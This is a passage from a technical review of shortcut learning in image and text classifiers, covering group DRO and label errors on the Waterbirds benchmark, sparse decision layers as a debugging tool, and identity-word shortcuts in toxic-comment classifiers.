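The two η's are step sizes. If all four group weights are 0.25 and η_q is 0.1, a waterbird on land with a loss of 3 raises its group's weight to about 0.31. An example with a loss of 0.1 would hardly change it.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, but not for new images. The group labels don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the task is to classify hair as blond or dark and the spurious cue is gender. In the group labels, they replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above ERM's 37.8%.

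The method has a more basic problem with large networks. If a network fits every training image, its loss is close to zero in all four groups, including the worst. The memorising network that ERM produces is then already a nearly perfect solution for group DRO, even if it does badly on new images of waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either by making weight decay 10,000 times stronger than usual or by training for one pass through the data instead of 300. They also searched over combinations of settings for each method. The table gives test accuracies on Waterbirds in percent.

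| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong weight decay | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| One pass | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Best settings found | 97.0 | 63.7 | 93.5 | 91.4 |

Limiting how closely a network fits the training data helps group DRO but makes ERM much worse. A network that can't fit every example has to make some errors, and under ERM, errors on the 56 exceptions raise the average loss least. After one pass through the training data, the ERM network classified only 6.7% of its worst group correctly, not much better than a classifier that uses the background alone. This fits the evidence that networks tend to learn the easy cue first.

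When the network fit the training data perfectly, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 17 points higher than ERM's. Sagawa and colleagues summarise the first row by saying that group DRO does no better than ERM in this setting, but that is roughly true only of their other two datasets.

Some of the final gain came from a correction for group size. With strong weight decay, group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training on the smallest group (56 images), compared with 1.0 point on the largest (3,498 images). The researchers therefore added a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, choosing C by trial. The term is about eight times larger for the smallest group than for the largest, so training gives the small group more weight than its training loss alone would. With the correction, worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from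 96.6% to 93.7%.

A much simpler method achieved most of group DRO's improvement on Waterbirds. When the researchers drew training examples equally often from each group and otherwise trained as usual, worst-group accuracy was 88.0%. Group DRO scored 3.4 points higher, a modest gain for a more complicated algorithm. It is easier to justify on the MultiNLI (MNLI) sentence pairs, where it reached 77.7%, while equal sampling reached 64.8%, slightly worse than ERM.

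### Mislabelled birds

Researchers compared methods on Waterbirds for three years without noticing that some of its labels were wrong. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found that some of the background photographs already contained birds, so an image labeled "landbird" could also show a waterbird. They removed these images by hand. They also found landbird species labeled "waterbird", corrected the labels and released the new version of the dataset.

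Jo and colleagues identify the three species as the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark, all of which live on land. All three names contain "tern", and terns are on the list of waterbirds, so a careless text search is the likely cause.

On the corrected images, ERM reached 80.8% on the worst group, compared with 60% in the original paper. The corrections probably don't explain all of this rise, because the 60% came from a different team's training run. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, got 74.9% from ERM on a training set with the original group counts. Jo and colleagues' comparison is cleaner because they trained group DRO themselves on both sets of labels. Worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with the original labels and 94.1% with the corrected ones.

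A difference of three or four points on the original dataset may have nothing to do with backgrounds. Meadowlarks are mislabelled as waterbirds, so a classifier that correctly calls a meadowlark in a forest a landbird is marked wrong, while one that has learned the error from the training labels is marked right.

The error also hid a weakness in the benchmark's design. Jo and colleagues built a harder version in which the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. Group DRO seemed to do better on this version (91.7%) than on the original, which was puzzling until they corrected the original's labels. Other methods did worse on the harder version despite its cleaner labels. For example, LISA, which blends pairs of training images, fell from 89.2% to 79.1%. The standard test has a similar mix of species in training and testing, so it can make a method look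 more robust than it is.

The wrong labels are still in use. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) used Waterbirds to create a task of recognising 36 kinds of seabird, three of which are the pewee, the towhee and the meadowlark. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (October 2026) still marks all three as water species.

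### The balanced validation set

Most methods on Waterbirds have settings that strongly affect the result, as weight decay does for group DRO. Researchers usually choose the settings that give the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels and enough examples of each group. Waterbirds provides both, because Sagawa and colleagues could paste as many validation birds as they needed onto the wrong background. They balanced the validation set this way to compare methods under stable conditions, and warned that tuning would be harder and noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data.

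The validation set also has many rare examples. If waterbirds make up the same share of its roughly 1,200 images as they do of the training set, about 140 of the images show waterbirds on land, more than twice the number in the training set. A real project with that many rare examples would probably train on them, as methods that retrain only the last layer do.

Even methods presented as working without group labels can need these labels. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) first trains an ordinary network briefly and collects the training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second network on the same data, with those examples repeated many times. The first network tends to fail where the background misleads it, so the repeated examples include many from the minority groups without anyone having to label them. The method reaches 86.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds,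 but Liu and colleagues found that group labels on the validation set were essential for tuning it. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy is 81.1% with those labels and 40.6% without them, which is lower than ERM's 47.2%, according to figures that Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues collected.

### Agreement with other benchmarks

If Waterbirds measures how well a method prevents shortcuts in general, methods that do well on it should also do well on similar benchmarks. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun checked this in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), using published scores for 22 methods. Waterbirds scores were only mildly correlated with CelebA scores, and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a set of objects photographed in varied contexts. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++.

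Bell and colleagues then set three requirements for a useful benchmark:

- ERM must do clearly worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods must get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark must rank methods in much the same way as benchmarks that test a similar problem.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they needed a measure of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They trained one network with ERM and another with extra weight on examples from small groups. They then compared the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct labels Y in the worst test group, given its images or texts X:

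$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, \text{reweighted network})}{P(Y \mid X, \text{ERM network})}$$

A high K means that the network does much better on the worst group when training discourages the shortcut. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and 2.39 for CelebA. For NICO++ it is −0.47, so reweighting made the worst group harder, and that group's difficulty must come mainly from something other than the shortcut. The disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++ therefore shows that success on Waterbirds may not carry over to tasks that are hard for other reasons, but it is not strong evidence against either benchmark.

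Waterbirds met all three requirements and tied for the highest score on the third. The score slightly overstates how well it did, because the benchmark it tied with, Citybirds, is a near-copy and is bound to agree with it. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds by giving the same kind of birds urban and rural backgrounds. Waterbirds did less well on the second requirement. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods was 5.3 points, compared with 13.9 on CelebA, so methods are harder to tell apart on Waterbirds. Chance differences matter more when scores are close together, and in the original paper the limited number of test images alone gave the worst-group score of 91.4% a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

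The study does little to show whether Waterbirds results apply to toxic comments, because K depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues used different networks for images and text. MultiNLI, the only other text benchmark, failed the third requirement, so there was no suitable benchmark to compare with CivilComments.

They suggest computing K for one's own data and choosing the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest K. In six of eight tests, this beat the usual practice of choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks. The gains can be small, though. On Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from around the world, accuracy in the worst region rose only from 58.7% to 59.3%. Computing K also requires group labels, which many projects don't have.

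### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Published scores for the same method vary so much that a ranking taken from several papers means little. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for ERM and group DRO, including scores reported by Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) in *SAGE*.

| Source | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, best settings | 63.7 | 91.4 |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, corrected images | 80.8 | 89.3 |
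| Jo and colleagues, original labels | 62.6 | 90.6 |
| Roder and Schweighofer | 74.9 | 82.2 |
| Luo and colleagues | 73.2 | 89.9 |

Group DRO's advantage over ERM ranges from 7 to 28 points. The low figure from Roder and Schweighofer may be partly due to tuning, because they chose when to stop training by ordinary validation accuracy so that no method could use group labels for that choice. Comparisons also mix versions of the dataset. Luo and colleagues list MaskTune's 86.4%, measured on the corrected images, in the same column as the 86.7% that Liu and colleagues got on the original ones.

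The highest scores have risen little since 2019, but newer methods reach similar scores with less information. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4% for group DRO and 91.7% for MAPLE, a later method that takes group labels only from the validation set. Luo and colleagues report 92.9% for retraining the last layer. Given the label errors, scores may not rise much further.

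Luo and colleagues cluster the training images with a pretrained network, assuming that images with similar backgrounds will end up together. They then adapt an image generator to these clusters and produce new images, mostly for the rare clusters. They also generate a balanced validation set and retrain the last layer on it, so they need neither group labels nor an existing balanced validation set. Worst-group accuracy is 89.5%, compared with 73.2% for ERM. The method depends on the spurious cue being conspicuous enough to shape the clusters, as backgrounds usually are.

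Roder and Schweighofer instead assume the cue is somewhere in the background. They marked roughly where the bird was in 287 images and trained a small network to find the birds in the rest. Their program cuts out each bird, fills the hole in the background with a generative model, and pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds during training. They tested the method with the full training set and with all 240 minority images removed.

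| Method | Worst group, full training set | Worst group, no minority images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Retraining the last layer | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Background swapping | about 93 | 92.2 |

Without minority images, group DRO has only two groups to balance, and the background predicts the label in both. Swapping backgrounds creates the missing combinations, so it needs few real examples of them. Waterbirds is an especially favourable test for this method because its test images are also cut-out birds on new backgrounds. Results are more mixed on Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog pictures that are not cut-and-paste composites. In its easiest setting, background swapping scored 88.9% on the worst group and ERM scored 89.1%, though swapping scored much higher in most of the harder settings.

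Roder and Schweighofer also tested large pretrained models without training them on Waterbirds. CLIP, which matches images to text, scored 31.5% on the worst group, and SAM 3, which finds objects from a verbal description, scored 38.0%. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from 2025, reached 70.6% when prompted to ignore the background, and did much worse without that instruction. These are open models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

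These low scores are hard to interpret. *SpurLens* (2025) also found large gaps between backgrounds in every vision-language model it tested on Waterbirds, but notes that the models may err because the pasted images look unnatural. Such models were not trained on the Waterbirds training set, so any link they make between water and waterbirds comes from other data. The effect of the prompt suggests that the background did mislead Qwen3-VL, since the images were equally unnatural with both prompts.

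The labels also cause problems for these models. The dataset counts the ringed kingfisher as a landbird even though it catches fish, and the models haven't been given that convention. The original labels list the Western Meadowlark as a waterbird, so a model that correctly classifies it as a landbird is marked wrong.

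## Sparse decision layers as a debugging tool, 2021

Someone must already suspect the background and have labelled it before worst-group accuracy can reveal that a classifier does badly on waterbirds in front of land. Wong and colleagues wanted a tool that works without that suspicion, and tried it on ordinary image and text classifiers, not on Waterbirds.

The method has four steps:

1. Take a trained network and freeze everything before its decision layer.
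2. Run the training examples through the network, record their deep features, and standardise each feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Discard the old decision layer and fit a new one to the same labels, with a penalty that makes most weights exactly zero.
4. Inspect the features that still have a weight.

Standardising the features matters because the penalty depends on the size of the weights. Without it, a feature with large values would need only a small weight, so the penalty would have little effect on it.

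### The elastic net

The penalty in step 3 is the elastic net, a standard method in statistics. It is easiest to write down for a model with a single numerical output. Let h̃ᵢ be the standardised deep features of example i, yᵢ its label, β the new weights and β₀ a constant. The new layer minimises

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\tilde{h}_i^\top\beta + \beta_0 - y_i\right)^2 + \lambda\left[\alpha\sum_j|\beta_j| + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_j\beta_j^2\right]$$

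The first term is the prediction error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty relative to it. A classifier uses a classification loss instead of the squared error and has a separate set of weights for each class.

Inside the brackets, the sum of absolute values is the L1 part and the sum of squares is the L2 part. The L1 part grows by the same amount for each unit of weight, however small the weight already is, so a weight that hardly reduces the error goes to zero. The L2 part pulls less on a weight as it shrinks and almost never removes it completely. It is mainly useful when features carry nearly the same information. If two features are duplicates, the L1 part is the same whether one has a weight of 1 or each has a weight of 0.5, so the choice between these options is arbitrary. The sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the L2 part favours keeping both. For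 someone looking for shortcuts, this makes it less likely that one of two water features is dropped by chance.

The solver alternates between a step that reduces the prediction error and a step that shrinks every weight:

$$\text{shrink}(\beta) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\beta-\lambda_1}{1+\lambda_2} & \text{if } \beta > \lambda_1 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\beta+\lambda_1}{1+\lambda_2} & \text{if } \beta < -\lambda_1 \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

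Here λ₁ is the step size times λα, and λ₂ is the step size times λ(1−α). If λ₁ is 0.05 and λ₂ is 0.01, a weight of 0.30 becomes (0.30 − 0.05)/1.01, or about 0.248. A weight of 0.04 is below the 0.05 threshold and becomes 0, whereas the L2 part alone would have left it at 0.0396. The next error-reducing step may push the weight up again, but it stays above zero only if that step takes it past 0.05. A feature's weight therefore stays nonzero only if the feature keeps reducing the error enough to outweigh the shrinkage.

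Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so the solver computes a series of layers, called the regularisation path. It starts with a λ large enough to make every weight zero and lowers it in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, using each solution as the starting point for the next. Features enter one after another, beginning with the one most strongly correlated with the label. Wong and colleagues set aside a tenth of the training data for validation and chose the sparsest layer whose accuracy was no more than 5% below that of the best layer on the path. They describe the 5% as illustrative, and a user who cares more about accuracy can pick a denser layer from the path.

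Existing software couldn't do this at the scale of modern datasets. The standard package, glmnet, updates one weight at a time and doesn't use graphics processors. Wong and colleagues' solver, glm-saga, updates the weights from small batches of examples and stores the latest prediction error for every example to correct for the randomness of the batches. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images, glmnet took nearly 13 hours to compute a path over 2,048 deep features, while glm-saga took 33 minutes on a graphics card. With only 1,000 examples, glmnet was faster, taking 2 minutes to glm-saga's 9. For the million images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, glm-saga needed about six hours.

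### What a deep feature responds to

A layer with 20 weights per class is still unreadable if its inputs have names like "feature 1,207", so Wong and colleagues used two existing tools to interpret the features.

Feature visualisation, which is used for images, starts from an arbitrary picture and changes the pixels step by step to make the chosen feature as active as possible. The result is often hard to interpret for ordinary networks. It is clearer for adversarially trained networks, whose training includes images with small changes designed to fool them. Wong and colleagues used such a network for many of their illustrations.

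The other tool, LIME, normally explains a single prediction. It fits a simple linear model that relates the parts of an input to the network's output near that input. Wong and colleagues used the activation of one deep feature as the output instead of the class score. For images, they took the test picture that activated the feature most and marked the regions responsible. For text, they ran LIME on every sentence in the validation set and averaged the results for each word w:

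$$\bar{a}_w = \frac{1}{K_w}\sum_{(i,j):\,w_{ij}=w} a_{ij}$$

Here aᵢⱼ is the LIME weight of the j-th word in sentence i, and K_w is the number of times w occurs. They then drew the 30 words with the highest averages as a word cloud. The average does not account for how often a word occurs, so a word that occurs once with a weight of 0.5 appears larger than one that occurs a hundred times with an average of 0.3.

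In word clouds for a film-review classifier, the three features with the largest weights for "positive" in the sparse layer all responded to positive words. In the original layer, the second most important feature for "positive" responded to negative words. For the ImageNet class "quill", the sparse layer's features seemed to detect a feathery texture and a glass bottle in the background, and the bottle looks like a shortcut.

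### Do a few features describe the model?

A simpler way to debug a network would be to keep its original dense decision layer and look only at the features with the largest weights. To compare this with using a sparse layer, Wong and colleagues measured accuracy with all features, with only the top features for each class (ten for images, five for text), and with only the rest. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on Places-10, which has ten kinds of scene, 50% on film reviews, and 0.1% on ImageNet.

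| Task | Dense: all | Dense: top | Dense: rest | Sparse: all | Sparse: top | Sparse: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03 | 58.46 | 55.22 | 72.24 | 69.78 | 10.84 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 61.23 | 28.99 | 34.65 | 59.99 | 45.82 | 19.83 |
| Places-10 | 83.30 | 83.60 | 81.20 | 77.40 | 77.40 | 10.00 |
| Film reviews | 91.51 | 53.10 | 91.28 | 90.37 | 90.37 | 50.92 |

On ImageNet, using only about 20 to 30 features per class instead of 2,048 reduced accuracy by less than two points. The sparse layer's top ten features account for nearly all of its accuracy, and it has little accuracy without them. The film-review classifier is the clearest evidence against interpreting a dense layer by its largest weights. The dense layer's top five features alone do little better than guessing, and removing them hardly changes accuracy.

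Places-10 doesn't fit the pattern as well. The dense layer's top ten features were as accurate as the whole layer, but the remaining features together were almost as accurate too. The dense layer contains the same information many times over, so a person who reads ten features learns only one of several ways it could reach its predictions. Sparsity also reduced accuracy more on this task, by 5.9 points. Some of the contrast in the table follows from the design, because ten features are a large share of a sparse layer with only 20 or 30 per class.

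High accuracy with few features doesn't guarantee that people understand those features. Wong and colleagues therefore showed crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk visualisations of five features for an unnamed class, each with its weight. The workers then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. The correct answer was the image to which the model gave the highest probability for that class, regardless of what the image showed. Workers chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense layer, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With the sparse layer, they still chose correctly 57.3% of the time when the correct image belonged to a different class, so they weren't just recognising a typical example of the object.

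The result is probably too favourable to sparse layers. The researchers drew the five features at random from all those whose weight was at least 5% of the largest. A dense layer probably has many more such features than the sparse one, which used 39 per class on average, so five would reveal less about the dense layer. Workers might have done better with the dense layer's five largest. The experiment also used an adversarially trained network, whose features are easier to visualise. Its sparse version was right only 57.65% of the time on ImageNet, and the study doesn't show whether people could predict an ordinary network's output as well.

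### Looking for spurious patterns in ImageNet

To find a model's shortcuts, people must recognise when a feature responds to something other than the object, which takes more than predicting the model's output. Wong and colleagues tested whether people could do this for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with its original decision layer and with a sparse one.

Three pictures of snorkels that activate the same feature may all contain water, a face and a plastic tube, and an annotator can't tell which of these the feature detects. To narrow down the possibilities, the researchers looked for features with a substantial weight in two classes. For 1,000 such pairs of classes from each model, they showed annotators the three pictures from each class that most activated the shared feature. Annotators said whether all six pictures shared a pattern, described it, and decided for each class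 whether it was part of the object or its surroundings. The researchers called patterns in the surroundings spurious.

Annotators found a common pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer than with the dense one. The patterns they named most often were colours and shapes. They judged a smaller share of the sparse layer's patterns to be spurious. The definition of spurious is easy for annotators to apply but leaves out any misleading cue that is physically part of the object, such as a colour that happens to be common in the training pictures.

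ImageNet has no planted cue to check these judgements against, so Wong and colleagues edited pictures to see whether the model relied on the patterns. Annotators had linked chain-link fences to the class "ballplayer" and water to "snorkel". The researchers took pictures of other things, marked a region by hand, and blended in a fence or some water from images on the web. The sparse model then consistently classified the pictures as ballplayers and snorkels, while the same edits fooled the original network only "in some cases". The sparse model's response to the edits is much better evidence than the annotators' descriptions, although the researchers show only selected examples and give no success rate.

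A similar experiment on film reviews measured how often changing one word reversed the predicted sentiment. A program picked a word that contributed to the prediction through one deep feature and replaced it with a random word from the opposite side of that feature's word cloud. For instance, "something likable about the marquis" became "something irritating about the marquis". The swaps reversed the sparse model's prediction 73.1% of the time and the dense model's 52.2%. This is evidence that the word clouds describe features that affect the output, and that they do so more reliably for the sparse layer. It doesn't expose a shortcut, because the new word often changes the real sentiment too.

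A sparse layer can also help to trace individual mistakes. Suppose a network predicts class p when the correct class is l. Feature j has contributed

$$\gamma_j = (w_{pj} - w_{lj})\,h_j(x)$$

to the lead of the wrong class over the right one. For more than 30% of the sparse model's errors on ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected the prediction. In a follow-up with the adversarially trained network, annotators who didn't know either class said that the feature responsible matched the picture 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random feature. So the feature had usually responded to something people could see, and the mistake was to treat it as evidence for the class. One feature for maracas responded to red tips, and Wong and colleagues suggest adding training pictures of maracas without them.

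### The refitted layer is a new model

The fence and water edits worked better on the sparse model than on the original because the two models weight the same deep features differently, so a shortcut in one need not be a shortcut in the other. This matters to someone who wants to find out what is wrong with a network already in use. Someone willing to use the sparse model instead is unaffected, since the sparse model's remaining features and weights fully determine its scores.

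Sparsity can even create a shortcut. Suppose that one deep feature responds equally to waterbirds and to water, and another responds only to water. A dense layer can give the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, so that the water cancels out and the score depends only on the bird. If the penalty removes the second feature, the score depends on the water as well. Sparsity can also remove a shortcut. The original layer might put a weight of 0.01 on each of 100 features that rise by one unit when water appears, which adds one point to the score. The penalty may remove all of them if a few bird features fit the labels nearly as well.

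The 5% rule adds to the risk because it is based only on average accuracy. On Waterbirds, the background alone gives 95% accuracy on images like those in the training set, so the rule could select a layer that uses no features of the birds, even if the original network relied on them considerably.

Still, the sparse layer is informative about the original. Some of the image edits caused both models to misclassify, and when Wong and colleagues added a word to toxic comments, the original classifier's prediction often changed too, though less often than the sparse one's. The sensible way to use the method on an existing network is to treat the surviving features as cues the network may rely on, then change each cue in real inputs and see whether the original network's output changes.

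*Salient ImageNet* (2021) keeps the last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 instead of refitting it, picks out the five most important features for each class, and has people label each one as core or spurious. The labels therefore apply to the original model. The drawback is that five features of a dense layer may leave out most of what it uses. In the table above, the top ten features of a similar network, chosen by weight, gave only 29.0% accuracy out of a possible 61.2%.

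### Later tests and successors, to 2026

The main line of later work trains an interpretable network instead of explaining an existing one. In *Take 5*, Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023) argue that people can keep only about five features in mind, and that Wong and colleagues' layers lose too much accuracy with so few because the deep features stay fixed. To build their SLDD-Model, they first train the network with an extra loss that encourages features to respond to different parts of the image. They then select 50 features, use glm-saga to give each class about five of them, and finally retrain the rest of the network to suit the new layer.

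*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) replaced glm-saga with an optimisation that gives every class exactly five features, all with a weight of 1. Two classes that share four features then differ in exactly one, which a person can look at. In one trained model, the Rottweiler and Doberman classes differed only in the feature for the head, and the model confused the two breeds when the head was hidden.

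The same paper includes a test called TravelingBirds, which resembles Waterbirds. Each of 200 bird species appears in front of its own type of scene during training and random scenes during testing. The table shows accuracy in percent. Q-SENN is an intermediate version from the same group.

| Model | Features per class | ImageNet | Ordinary bird photographs | TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
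| Original ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 76.1 | 84.2 | 33.8 |
| Sparse layer refitted with glm-saga | 5 | 58.0 | 75.0 | 35.6 |
| SLDD-Model | 5 | 72.7 | 82.2 | 62.6 |
| Q-SENN | 5 | 74.3 | 82.8 | 67.0 |
| QPM | 5 | 74.2 | 82.9 | 64.7 |
| QPM, preferring central features | 5 | not reported | 82.4 | 68.9 |

With five features per class, the 2021 method loses 18 points on ImageNet, so the small loss that Wong and colleagues reported depends on allowing 20 or more. On TravelingBirds, the refitted layer does about as badly as the original network. Sparsity alone evidently doesn't remove a shortcut when the features stay the same and the shortcut still predicts the training labels. This is mildly reassuring for diagnosis because it suggests that the refitted layer depends on the background about as much as the original does, though similar accuracy doesn't prove that the two use the same features.

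The models with retrained features do far better. One likely reason is that 200 species share 50 features, so each feature counts towards about 20 species on average, and a feature that recognises one species' scenery is of little use for the others. Sharing features this way wouldn't help on Waterbirds, which has only two classes. The extra training loss may also have contributed to the improvement.

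The last row is an example of debugging with a readable layer. A user who notices that a model's features focus on the background can adjust the optimisation to favour features that are most active away from the image's edges. This raised accuracy on TravelingBirds by about four points.

Users can also learn almost nothing from a very sparse layer. Norrenbrock and colleagues applied glm-saga to a newer set of ResNet-50 weights and reached 66% accuracy on ImageNet with 1.1 features per class. Those features were already close to detectors for whole classes. If the score for "snorkel" comes from a single snorkel feature, the decision layer is easy to read but doesn't show whether the network recognises the tube or the water. Any shortcut is then inside the feature, and users can find it only through visualisation or edited images.

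The opposite problem is a feature with several unrelated meanings, which any single label can only approximate. One QPM feature responded strongly to a red eye when the choice was between the Bronzed Cowbird and the similar Shiny Cowbird, but it lost this sensitivity across all species because it also detected other things. A label that correctly described the feature in pictures of cowbirds would therefore be wrong for other birds.

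*MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) splits such features after training. For each one, it records which internal units are active in the images that use it, sorts the images into clusters, and assigns each class only to the clusters in which it appears. In a test, models trained on a mixture of birds and cars, which presumably share no concepts except colour, had features that served both. The method separated the birds from the cars in every such feature. On ImageNet, the model listed several candidate classes per image, enough to include the right one 88% of the time. The split reduced these lists to 66% of their original length, because a feature no longer raised the scores of classes unrelated to the pattern in the image. A person still has to interpret the clusters, because the method doesn't name them.

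Other successors adapt the readable layer to new settings. *CHiQPM* (2025) lets features count for a class but not against it, and *DINO-QPM* (2026) puts such a layer on top of a large pretrained vision network.

All of these methods leave the computation of the deep features opaque or explain it afterwards. Researchers working on language models have begun to extend sparsity to the whole network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, trains models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and then isolates the small part of the network that performs a given task. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons can be active at once. It tests whether the neurons have clear meanings by having a language model describe each one from the text that activates it most, then use the description to predict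 which of 20 new passages will activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, 43% better than for a dense model of equal quality, which implies about 61% for the dense model. Guessing would give 50%.

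## What sparse layers showed about toxic-comment classifiers

Researchers already knew which shortcut to look for in toxic-comment classifiers, unlike in ImageNet classifiers. Wong and colleagues fitted sparse decision layers to two public toxic-comment classifiers. Toxic-BERT was known to treat identity terms as a sign of toxicity, and Debiased-BERT's developers had tried to prevent this.

### Identity words in the two classifiers

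Most comments are harmless, so a classifier that never flags anything can be right more than 90% of the time. Wong and colleagues therefore tested their classifiers on equal numbers of toxic and harmless Wikipedia comments, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows percent accuracy with all features and with only the five that have the largest weights.

| Model | Original layer, all | Original layer, top five | Sparse layer, all | Sparse layer, top five |
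|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-BERT | 83.33 | 55.35 | 82.47 | 82.33 |
| Debiased-BERT | 91.61 | 50.00 | 87.59 | 78.58 |

Five features account for nearly all the accuracy of the sparse Toxic-BERT, so their word clouds show most of what that model uses. For Debiased-BERT, using only five features lowers accuracy by nine points, and the sparse layer itself lowers it by four. The top five features of the original layers are nearly useless on their own.

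Names of nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the words in the word clouds for the sparse Toxic-BERT's toxicity features, but only 7.5% of the words for the ten largest features of the original layer. Someone who inspected only those ten features could easily have missed the shortcut.

In the sparse Debiased-BERT, identity words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity. Instead, they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that detect *non-toxic* comments. The original layer's word clouds had the same pattern to a lesser degree. The model had apparently learned a reversed shortcut, treating the mention of a group as a sign that a comment is harmless, rather than learning to ignore identity terms.

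### Adding "christianity" to toxic comments

A word cloud lists the words that activate a feature but doesn't measure how much they change the prediction. To measure that, Wong and colleagues added "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the sparse Debiased-BERT had classified correctly. The sparse model then classified 74.4% of the altered sentences as non-toxic, compared with 62.2% for the original model.

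The second figure matters because a shortcut in the refitted model might not exist in the original. Wong and colleagues list only Wikipedia comments as toxicity data, so they apparently fitted Debiased-BERT's new layer to those. Wikipedia editors who discuss articles on Christianity may be unusually polite, so refitting alone could have produced the reversed shortcut. Refitting can't explain the original model's response, because its weights weren't changed.

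The 62.2% isn't strictly a flip rate, though, because the original model may have classified some of the sentences as non-toxic before the change. If the experiment used all the eligible sentences in the balanced test set, the accuracies in the table limit how many. The original model misclassified 8.4% of that set, so it missed at most 16.8% of the toxic comments, which make up half the set. By the same reasoning, the sparse model correctly classified at least 75.2% of the toxic comments. The original model can therefore have classified at most 22% of the sentences (16.8 divided by 75.2) as non-toxic before the change, so at least about 40% must have flipped.

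A bigger problem is that Wong and colleagues report no control word. Any harmless word added to the end of a short insult might lower its toxicity score, and "christianity" also makes the sentence ungrammatical. If "geology" flipped nearly as many predictions, the experiment would show that the model is sensitive to added words in general, not that it relies on identity terms. The word clouds give some reason to expect a difference, but they don't replace a control. Wong and colleagues also don't report how many sentences they tested.

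The model classifies a sentence as toxic if its score is at least 0.5, and the three examples in the paper started at 0.51 or 0.52. The score of one mild example, "Hey, quit removing FACTS from the article!!", fell from 0.51 to 0.45, the largest drop of the three. On the log-odds scale, where the decision layer adds up its evidence, that is a drop of about 0.24. The same drop would take a sentence from 0.90 to 0.88 and could flip only sentences that started below 0.56.

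So either most of the sentences started very close to the threshold, or the word had a much larger effect on other sentences than on the printed examples. The first explanation is quite possible for the sparse model, since the penalty that removes weights also shrinks the remaining ones and pulls scores towards the middle. The original layer's scores are probably more spread out, which makes its 62.2% harder to explain this way. Reporting the average change in log-odds would have avoided the problem, because it doesn't depend on the sentences' starting scores.

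"Christianity" is also unrepresentative of identity terms in general. In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) trained DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on 160,000 of the comments that Jigsaw released. With ordinary training, BPSN AUC, which is low when a model mistakes non-toxic comments about a group for toxic ones, was 0.912 for comments about Christians, the highest of the eight identities tested, and 0.764 for comments about black people. A correction that is too strong for "christianity" may be too weak for "black" or "gay", so a single model could have a reversed shortcut for one group and the original shortcut for another.

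The word clouds suggest that the reversal went beyond one religion, but the published versions are heavily censored. The team's blog post, *Debuggable Deep Networks*, illustrates Debiased-BERT with a feature that responds to words related to Christianity, so the test word may have come from the clearest case.

### Where the debiased model came from

Wong and colleagues suggest that the debiasing method proposed by Borkan and colleagues may not have had its intended effect. This is the wrong attribution. Borkan and colleagues supplied the comments with identity labels and the metrics, and the models they compared were versions of Perspective. The blog post credits Debiased-BERT to the organisers of a contest to build a less biased classifier, but the paper's own appendix traces both models to a public release by Unitary, a company that works on content moderation. Unitary presented its classifiers,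 under the name Detoxify, in *How well can we detoxify comments online?*

The experiment is therefore evidence about one company's model. It doesn't show that balancing the training data reverses the shortcut. Perspective's developers did balance the data, and it still gave harmless sentences with "gay" higher toxicity scores than other harmless sentences.

### How equal error rates can hide a reversed shortcut

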